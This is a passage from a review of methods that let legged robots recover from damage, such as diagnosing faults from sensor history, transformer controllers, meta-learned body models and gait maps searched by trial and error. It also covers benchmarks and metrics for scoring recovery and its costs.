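| Steps of history | Correct diagnoses, Ant | Correct diagnoses, six-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.3% | 47.8% |
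| 30 | 91.5% | 82.6% |
| 50 | 96.8% | 87.6% |

With only the damaged robot's readings and no simulated twin, accuracy at 50 steps was 92.8 percent for the Ant and 82.2 percent for the six-legged robot. The twin may be less useful on a physical robot, because any error in the simulation would also make the two differ and could be mistaken for damage.

A controller that received the diagnosis earned 60.7 percent more reward for forward movement on the Ant than a damage-trained controller without it. On the six-legged robot it earned 31.5 percent more and did better in 72.6 percent of the damage cases. Verma and colleagues expect the program to match unknown damage to the most similar known type, but they didn't test this.

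Gravina and colleagues needed much less history. They tried one, two, three, five and seven steps, and most of the improvement came from adding the second. They settled on three, or 0.06 seconds. Their task is easier in some ways, because only one joint loses power at a time. The observation also includes the gap between each joint's target and actual angles, which is a fairly direct sign of a limp joint. Some of the benefit of a second step may be unrelated to the fault, because the controller doesn't receive joint speeds, which can be calculated from two successive angles.

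During training, a second network that forecasts reward receives the joints' true condition, the motor torques and other information that the robot's sensors don't supply. It compresses this information into 32 numbers, which the controller learns to reproduce from its short history. The controller doesn't explicitly estimate the health of each joint. Over five training runs, the full method earned more reward than versions without the history or without this matching step.

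The controller also sets how fast the robot steps:

stepping frequency = 1.25 + 1.25 × extra output, in cycles per second

Gravina and colleagues argue that this matters more for heavy robots, which can't recover with quick corrective steps as easily as light ones. They compared the controller with one without the extra output, on flat ground at a commanded speed of 0.7 metres per second. When the front left knee lost power, both controllers switched to walking on three legs. With the extra output, the robot sped up its rhythm while one leg carried the weight and slowed down while two did. Without it, the robot's steps were irregular and its healthy joints moved more jerkily. The comparison covers only one fault at one speed, and although it shows smoother walking, it does not show fewer falls.

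### New injuries or a wider training range

A network trained on many injuries may do well in tests only because the test injuries resemble those in its training set. Two studies from 2025 used test injuries that were less similar to the training injuries.

Guo and Gao (2025), in *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer*, built a transformer that can apply what it learns with one leg to the others. A transformer is a neural network that processes a set of items and computes how much each should influence the rest. Here each leg is one item, described by its last ten steps of joint angles, speeds and commands, along with the motion of the trunk, and the same weights process every leg. Transformers usually add a fixed label to each item to mark its position, but the network could use such labels to learn separate behavior for each leg. Guo and Gao replaced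 the labels with an extra item that contains the previous commands for all the joints, which the network can use to work out where each leg is.

They trained it on a six-legged robot, either intact or with one of three joints limp. They then disabled each of the other nine thigh and calf joints in turn. In each 20-second test, the robot had to walk at 0.75 metres per second, so a robot that kept exactly to that speed would cover 15 metres.

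| Controller | Failures survived for the full 20 seconds | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Infers conditions from recent movement (RMA) | 2 of 9 | 5.8 m |
| Chooses among separately trained controllers (ROAM) | 3 of 9 | 7.5 m |
| Transformer with fixed leg labels | 5 of 9 | 9.2 m |
| Full transformer | 9 of 9 | 14.2 m |

The other controllers' falls show that this damage was not easy to survive, even with six legs. The fixed-label version is the closest comparison, and its four failures suggest that sharing experience between legs matters. The distances need some caution because, for three of the nine joints, the full network's average is exactly 10.00 metres above the fixed-label version's, which may be a copying error. But the fall times give the same ranking, and a robot that stays up for 20 seconds could plausibly walk that far.

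The network generalised to the same kind of injury in another place. Every simulated fault in the tests was a single limp joint, as in training, and the design makes it easy to transfer a response from one leg to another. A similar design without plasticity might therefore also have handled Najarro and Risi's unseen leg injury.

Guo and Gao also tested the controllers on a physical Go1. Only the front right leg had been impaired in training, but for this test they weakened the motors of one leg and tied a hind leg with string to limit how far its calf could move. The robot walked 2.8 metres in ten seconds with the transformer and didn't move at all with the RMA-type controller.

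Yu and colleagues studied a bigger change between training and testing, from missing parts to dead ones. They trained separate expert controllers for the intact five-module robot, the loss of each single limb, the loss of both hind limbs, and a lone module. They recorded these experts for about 360 million time steps and trained one transformer to copy them. The transformer receives the last 60 steps, or three seconds, of readings and commands from all five modules, but no information about which modules are still attached.

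In the training recordings, the readings for severed modules were taken as they rolled around on their own. A dead module that is still attached produces different readings because it hangs limp and moves with the rest of the body. To test this, Yu and colleagues set the torque of one or two modules to zero in simulation. They report that the new controller generalised "reasonably well", and it moved the robot faster than the original in most cases. It also beat the original in almost all tests with new combinations of missing limbs, such as two diagonally opposite ones.

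The tests compare the new controller only with the original, which is a weak baseline because it was trained solely on the intact robot. They therefore can't show whether the new controller succeeded because of its memory, because it learned to copy experts, or simply because it was trained on damaged robots. Testing an ordinary network trained on the same amputations would have helped to separate these explanations.

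Damage training did not appear to slow the intact robot. The new controller reached 105.3 percent of the original's speed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One possible reason for the lack of slowdown is that the transformer copied a specialist for each body instead of having to find one cautious gait for all of them.

### Updating a model of the body

A robot can also adjust to damage by correcting its own predictions. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to predict the robot's next state from its current state and command. At every time step, their program adjusts this model to fit the robot's most recent movements:

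adapted weights = starting weights − α × slope of the recent prediction error

The slope shows how the error would change if each weight increased slightly, and α sets the size of the adjustment. On the Ant, the recent error covers 16 steps. The program then uses the adapted model to predict the results of 1,000 command sequences, each 15 steps long, and favours those with the highest predicted reward. It issues the first command, returns to the starting weights and repeats.

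In the one-number robot, the model's only adjustable number could be its estimate of the motor's health. Suppose the estimate is 1, the true health is 0.2, the tilt is 0.5 and the command is −0.4. The model predicts that the next tilt will be 0.20, but it is actually 0.52. With α = 3, one adjustment lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.23, close to the true 0.2. With α = 0.1, the estimate falls only to 0.97, and with α = 10 it falls to −1.56, which would mean the motor pushes backwards.

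A single adjustment to an ordinary large network with thousands of weights may do little good. Nagabandi and colleagues therefore used meta-learning to train the starting weights so that one adjustment, based on a short stretch of movement, improves predictions for the next stretch.

They trained the model with various legs of the Ant disabled, then disabled a leg that had always worked in training when they tested it. They did the same with the joints of HalfCheetah, and also disabled joints and legs in the middle of a run. In all of these tests, their method outperformed a model that never changed and an ordinary model adjusted at every step. Every method had only the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of experience, which is very little for methods that learn commands directly. One such method, which was also designed to adapt, did better on the Ant with a disabled leg when it trained for much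 longer.

One test used a physical six-legged robot small enough to hold in one hand. The team collected about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces, with all six legs attached, and then removed a leg. The robot stayed near its intended path with the adapted model but drifted away with the other two. When the robot was intact and on familiar surfaces, it followed paths about equally well with the adapted and unchanging models, so constant adjustment did not clearly worsen its performance.

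This robot was not trained with any injuries, which makes the test stricter than most of those above. But its main problem after losing a leg was drifting to one side rather than falling over. It also had little to coordinate, because it has only two motors, each driving the three legs on one side.

Hong and colleagues' 2026 method, which adds a running correction to a frozen model, is a recent relative of this approach.

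### Training on many bodies

Designers can vary the whole body during training instead of listing injuries. *LocoFormer* (2025) trains one transformer on about 100,000 randomly generated two-legged and four-legged robots, some with wheels. The network receives no description of its body, so it has to use a memory of up to 896 steps, or about 18 seconds, to work out how to move. Training took about 500 times as much computation as training a controller for a single robot.

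In simulation, the researchers tested it on ten intact commercial and research robots that were absent from training. On average, the robots covered 96 percent of the distance to a goal, compared with 99 percent for controllers trained on each robot separately. A transformer that received the exact body dimensions but remembered only 64 steps reached 78 percent. A long memory seems to have been more useful than exact body dimensions, at least for intact robots.

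The damage tests are demonstrations on physical robots, without success rates or comparisons with other controllers. When the researchers locked a Go2's knee while it was walking, the robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight back onto the other three legs and was walking again after two or three seconds. After they removed its lower legs, it stepped on the spot at first, then began to swing its thighs widely and moved forward. This took 7 to 8 seconds according to the main text, but "tens of seconds" according to a caption. When they disabled the wheels of a wheeled Go2, it started walking, and it went back to rolling when the wheels worked again.

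None of the training robots had three legs or missing lower legs, but their joint limits and motor stiffness varied widely, and a locked knee is much like a joint with extremely narrow limits. Training on varied bodies may therefore prepare a controller for many injuries that nobody planned for. The demonstrations can't show how often the method fails, or which injuries are still too different from anything in training for it to handle.

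The network's memory can also carry over from one attempt to the next. In another demonstration, the researchers had a robot try to walk on two legs without ankle motors, which was so unstable that the robot fell before the network could adjust. They kept the failed attempts in the network's memory, and on the third attempt the robot walked steadily. A damaged robot could learn from its falls in the same way, if it can get up or someone can lift it.

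## Recovery by trial and error, and how it is scored

Unlike zero-shot tests, some tests let a damaged robot practise. These tests have to measure how much movement the robot regains and how many attempts, how much time and how much wear the practice involves.

### Early recovery methods

Learning to walk again from scratch takes many attempts. Bongard and Lipson, in *Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change* (2004), cite a physical robot that needed 400 trials and nearly seven hours to regain 72 percent of its function. Their own simulated four-legged robot needed 3,550 trials to regain 80 percent after they broke one of its legs.

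Their method moves most of the practice into a simulator. The robot has eight motors and a small neural network with 68 weights. After the damage, the robot sends its sensor readings to a program that simulates combinations of up to four faults, such as a missing limb, a weak motor or a jammed joint. The program looks for the combination that best reproduces the readings, then evolves a new network for that body. The robot tries the new network, and the program uses the new readings to improve its next diagnosis. In most cases, four trials restored the robot's movement.

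The program compares only the first 20 time steps of each attempt, because even robots with nearly the same damage soon move differently. An earlier version, which compared the distances walked, failed on faults such as a motor at half strength.

The "physical" robot in these tests was a simulation, so the program could in principle find an exact match. The program did worse with faults missing from its list, such as two motors receiving the same command. In one test without damage, the robot still walked further on its fourth trial than at the start because evolution had kept improving the network. Some of the distance regained after damage may therefore come from extra training that would also have helped an intact robot.

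Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, tested recovery on a physical six-legged robot without diagnosing the damage. Their program evolves gaits in a simulation of the intact robot. It pauses 25 times to run one on the real robot for three seconds, and records how far the distance travelled differs from the prediction. From these tests, it learns to estimate the difference for other gaits. It then favours gaits that are fast in simulation and likely to work on the robot, such as those that keep a broken leg off the ground.

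A hand-designed gait took the intact robot 0.78 metres in three seconds, but at most 0.26 metres after any of five injuries. The program found gaits that typically covered 0.30 to 0.65 metres. Koos and colleagues tried a diagnosing method based on Bongard's later work, but it found no working gait for any of the injuries they tested it on. Its models sometimes did not reflect the real damage, and gaits that worked in the models failed on the robot.

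### A map of gaits made in advance

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, cut the practice to about a minute by doing most of the work before damage occurs. Their robot also has six legs, with 18 motors. Each gait is a set of 36 numbers that determine when and how far the joints swing.

A program first builds a map of varied gaits in a simulation of the intact robot. The map sorts gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Five possible values for each of six legs give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The program starts with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly picks a gait from the map, changes some of its parameters and simulates the result. A new gait enters the map if its cell is empty or holds a slower gait. After 40 million rounds, which take about two weeks on one computer, the map holds about 13,000 gaits.

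After damage, the robot uses the map as a first guess. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each gait a predicted speed and an uncertainty, corrects this guess after every test:

predicted speed = speed in the map + correction from tests of similar gaits

The robot then tests the gait with the highest value of

predicted speed + 0.05 × uncertainty

for five seconds and measures its progress with an onboard camera. It stops when

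best measured speed ≥ 0.9 × highest predicted speed

or after 20 tests, a limit that it reached in only 2 of 240 experiments.

One failed test can rule out a whole group of similar gaits. Suppose the map predicts a speed of 0.35 m/s for gait A, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.05 m/s. The model lowers its prediction for A by 0.30. If the model assigns gait B a similarity of 0.5 to A, it lowers B's prediction by half as much, from 0.33 to 0.18. Gait C barely uses the damaged leg and is too different from A to be affected, so its prediction stays at 0.25 and the robot tries it next. If C reaches 0.23 m/s and no other prediction is higher, the search ends.

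The stopping rule does not guarantee 90 percent of the intact speed, because the highest prediction falls as tests disappoint.

The table gives speeds on the physical robot in metres per second. Those for the search are medians of 40 runs.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
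| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damage conditions, the search took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. A similar search over the 36 numbers without the map found no working gait.

The gait that failed was designed by hand and was not a neural network, so its drop in speed from 0.24 to about 0.04 m/s doesn't show how badly a trained network would cope with the same injuries. The gaits in the map aren't networks either; they follow fixed rhythms and don't respond to sensor readings during a stride.

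### Maps of neural network gaits

The same kind of map can store neural networks. *Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot* (Pouroullis, Blore and colleagues, 2025) compared five types of controller on a simulated six-legged robot. It tested them with one failed leg and with three arrangements of two failed legs, and varied the number of cells in the map.

Two of the controller types were neural networks that received the 18 joint angles and a steady rhythm signal. Evolution set the connections directly in one, while a second network generated them in the other. The remaining types were preplanned foot paths, coupled oscillators, and pattern generators that restarted when a foot touched the ground. The scores in the table combine the speed and variety of the gaits in each map, averaged over 20 runs and all the damage scenarios.

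| Controller | 5,000 cells | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, evolved directly | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Network, generated by another network | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Foot-triggered generators | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Preplanned foot paths | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Coupled oscillators | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The directly evolved network with a 10,000-cell map also gave the fastest gaits after damage, at 0.68 of the maximum speed. Larger maps did not improve its results, perhaps because each map had 40 million simulated attempts regardless of size, so larger maps had fewer attempts per cell. The average fell from 4,000 per cell with 10,000 cells to 1,000 with 40,000.

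These results suggest that networks suit this kind of recovery, but they do not show why, since the controllers also differ in their sensors and in how evolution could change them. The damage was fairly mild, because Pouroullis and colleagues locked each failed leg in a retracted position, where it could not drag. The damaged robot was also simulated, so its gaits did not have to work on a physical one.

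Large networks need a better way to fill the map than random changes to their weights. In *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution*, Colas, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) used networks with about 100,000 weights on the Ant. Random changes filled many cells, but with poor gaits. After damage, the best of these gaits scored about 1,000, the same as standing still. Evolution strategies produced far fewer gaits but much better ones, and the Ant could move after losing any single joint or whole leg. Each addition to the map took about 10,000 episodes.

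A single network can also store many gaits. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on a physical Unitree A1 for five hours. The network receives sensor readings and two numbers that select a gait. After damage, the robot searches for a good pair of numbers without changing the network's weights. In one run with a failed leg, it recovered within eight trials.

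This method outperformed both a network with one gait and a network with eight in 5 of 9 simulated damage scenarios and 3 of 5 physical ones. The physical results come from only two runs. Grillotti and colleagues also identify a weakness of sharing one network. Many of its gaits rely on the same legs, so if one of those legs fails, many of the alternatives fail too.

### The nine-trial benchmark

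The studies above use different robots, injuries and numbers of trials, so their results are hard to compare. Zhang (2026), in *Nine Trials to Recover*, proposes a common test for simulated soft robots, with no map made in advance. Each robot is built on a grid of five by five cells, which can be empty, rigid, soft or active. The active cells, or actuators, stretch and shrink in a steady rhythm:

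signal to actuator i = 1 + 0.5 × sin(2π × frequency × time + φᵢ)

The phase φᵢ sets when actuator i moves relative to the others. To damage a robot, the program chooses 20 percent of its actuators and holds their signal at the neutral value of 1. These actuators stay in the body but no longer drive it. A search method then looks for better phases.

Every method has nine trials of up to 500 steps each. It also knows the damaged robot's score with its old gait, J₀, without using up a trial. After q trials, the results are

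best score so far = max(J₀, J₁, …, J_q)

gain = best score so far − J₀

If the old gait scores 1.0 and the first three trials score 0.7, 1.4 and 1.2, the best score so far is 1.4 and the gain is 0.4. The gain can't be negative, because the robot can always go back to its old gait.

On a physical robot, this rule tends to overestimate performance because measurements vary. If ten gaits are equally good and each measurement has a random error of about 0.1, the best of the ten readings will be about 0.15 too high on average. Scoring the chosen gait on a new test removes this bias. Koos and colleagues did this with an external tracking system. In several of their experiments, a simpler search had found gaits that made the onboard camera greatly overestimate the distance travelled. Zhang's simulation doesn't have the bias from random error, since repeating a gait gives the same score.

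Each body's score is the lower of its two final scores, one for each of two different injuries. Using one score per body avoids counting two related results as independent evidence.

Zhang developed a reference method on 75 bodies. It uses three trials to shift the phases by increasing amounts, then fits a Gaussian process to the scores. For each of the other six trials, it compares 2,048 candidate gaits and tests the one with the largest expected improvement:

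expected improvement = average of max(0, possible score − best score so far)

This favours gaits with a good chance of beating the current best, including uncertain ones that might beat it by a lot.

For the main test, Zhang generated a second set of 75 bodies, chosen only by how well they moved when intact. Zhang sealed this set and fixed the criteria for success before testing any damage on it, which prevented anyone from choosing bodies or adjusting the method to suit the results.

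The reference method found a better gait for both injuries in 69 of the 75 bodies. The smaller of each body's two gains averaged 0.115 after three trials, 0.359 after six and 0.506 after nine. The last figure is about five cell widths of extra travel.

| Rival method | Bodies the rival improved | Average lead of the reference method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random phases | 27 | 0.311 | 0.206 to 0.416 |
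| Evenly spread phases (Sobol) | 34 | 0.258 | 0.147 to 0.369 |
| Sampling around good gaits (CEM) | 32 | 0.235 | 0.098 to 0.365 |
| Adaptive sampling (CMA-ES) | 35 | 0.235 | 0.131 to 0.338 |
| Local statistical model (TuRBO-style) | 55 | 0.100 | −0.107 to 0.252 |

The closest competing method also uses a Gaussian process, but searches only near the best gait found so far. The reference method scored higher on 52 of the 75 bodies, but the interval for its average lead includes zero, so it is unclear which is better. Only the comparisons with random phases and CEM were in the original plan. Zhang added the other three after seeing the reference method's results on these bodies, though the competing methods' settings were fixed beforehand.

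The ranking may also depend on the task. In a further test with the development bodies on ground with obstacles, evenly spread phases did better than the reference method.

The benchmark doesn't show how badly neural networks fail after damage, because its controllers have no sensors and so an injury can't give them unfamiliar inputs. Its scoring rules need only a score from each trial, so they would still work unchanged for neural networks.

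The search itself would be harder to transfer to a neural network's weights. A soft robot here has at most 25 phases to adjust, while even the small Ant network of Najarro and Risi has 12,288 weights. Nine trials would provide very little information about that many weights. It would be more practical to search a network like the one Grillotti and colleagues trained, in which two numbers select a gait.

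### How much of the loss returns

The gain is in points, which mean little without knowing how much the damage cost. The recovery fraction compares the two:

recovery fraction = (recovered score − damaged score) ÷ (intact score − damaged score)

A value of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means a return to the intact score. Adding the same number of points to all three scores doesn't change the fraction, so the 1,000 points the Ant earns by standing still would not distort it, although they would distort a retention ratio.

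The fraction of lost speed recovered depends heavily on which gait is used for the intact score. For the six-legged robot with a missing leg, using the hand-designed gait gives (0.21 − 0.04) ÷ (0.24 − 0.04) = 85 percent. The search also found a faster gait for the intact robot, at 0.32 m/s, and using that gait instead lowers the fraction to 61 percent.

The fraction can exceed one because the old gait may not have been the best one for the body. One of Zhang's soft robots travelled 21.26 cell widths when intact and 34.61 after damage and nine trials. Such a result depends as much on how good the old gait was as on how well the robot recovered. Giving the intact robot the same number of practice trials would help separate the two.

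If the damage doesn't change the robot's score, the recovery fraction is undefined, and if it lowers the score only slightly, the fraction can be huge. A robot that loses 0.01 points and then gains 0.10 has a recovery fraction of 10. Some of the soft robots moved better with stuck actuators than without. Zhang therefore calculates the fraction only for the 62 bodies that lost reward under the injury with the smaller gain, but keeps all 75 in the main comparison.

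Across those 62 bodies, the reference method regained 66.3 percent of the total lost reward, but the median body regained only 42.1 percent. The total gives more weight to bodies with large losses, so the median is a better guide to how much a typical robot recovers. For example, if one robot loses 10 points and regains 8, while another loses 1 and regains 0.1, together they regain 74 percent of the lost points, but their median recovery is 45 percent.

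### What practice costs

The number of trials is the most common measure of cost, but it leaves out much of the work.

| Study | Trials after damage | Time | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard and Lipson | 4 | About 4 hours of computing, including the original gait | Simulator |
| Koos and colleagues | 25 | About 20 minutes | Simulator |
| Cully and colleagues | 8 (median) | 66 seconds (median) | Simulator and two weeks of computing |

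Koos and colleagues ran 25 trials, which add up to only 75 seconds of walking. The experiments on the robot took about six minutes, and most of the remaining time was spent on computing, which faster computers would shorten without shortening the trials.

Whether practice is worth the time depends on how much longer the robot will be working. With a missing leg, Cully and colleagues' robot moves at 0.04 m/s with its old gait and 0.21 m/s with a recovered one. Even if it covers no distance during 66 seconds of practice, it will overtake a robot that kept limping about 82 seconds after practice began.

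The comparison is closer when the old gait still works fairly well. Kim (2026) tested this in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, using a simulated six-legged robot that started each trial in the pose and place where the last one ended, as it would in the field. The gaits were again adjustable patterns, not neural networks.

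Kim scores the quality of movement from 0 to 1, based on speed, straightness, energy use and stability, and reports the quality of the final gait separately from a summary of the whole recovery:

recovery summary = [sum of trial scores + (11 − number of trials) × final score] ÷ 11

The robot has up to ten trials, and each unused trial is given the score of the final gait. The summary score is the average of the ten trial scores and the final score. For example, a robot that scores 0.1 and 0.2 in two trials and ends with a gait that scores 0.6 has a summary score of 0.52. If it needs ten trials averaging 0.15 to find the same gait, its summary score is 0.19.

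In tests with a locked leg, Kim's method raised the final score by 0.098 compared with keeping the old gait, but lowered the summary by 0.035. The drop could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the old gait still working fairly well, so that poor trials fell further below it. After a leg broke or came off, the old gait worked much worse, and Kim's method raised the average summary slightly. The summary ignores duration, giving a short trial the same weight as the longer final run.

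Failed trials also need to count. When Koos and colleagues removed a hind leg, about half of the 25 trials tipped the robot over. Their program ignored these results, so it learned little about which gaits to avoid. It did no better than a simple local search, though the comparison had only five runs. Cully and colleagues' program instead gives a score of zero when a fall produces an impossible distance reading. In the nine-trial benchmark, an unstable run counts as one of the nine trials. Such runs were rare, at 0.30 percent for the reference method and 1.11 percent for random phases, but replacing them would have given the riskier methods extra attempts.

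Bongard and Lipson point out that repeated trials on a physical robot may also worsen the damage and drain limited energy. Even a successful gait may strain the remaining parts more. Zhang measured how far the edges of the soft robots' cells stretched or shrank. With the recovered gaits, the 99th percentile of these changes rose by about 1.25 percent on average, and it rose in 50 of the 69 bodies that improved. The measure describes changes in shape, so it can't show whether a real material would wear out sooner.

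Zhang also tried a rule under which the robot keeps a new gait only if it strains the body no more than the old one. This preserved 48.7 percent of the average gain, and 39 of the 75 bodies still improved under both injuries. But the rule applies only after the trials, so the robots still performed all 1,350 test gaits, 656 of which strained the body more than the old gait did.
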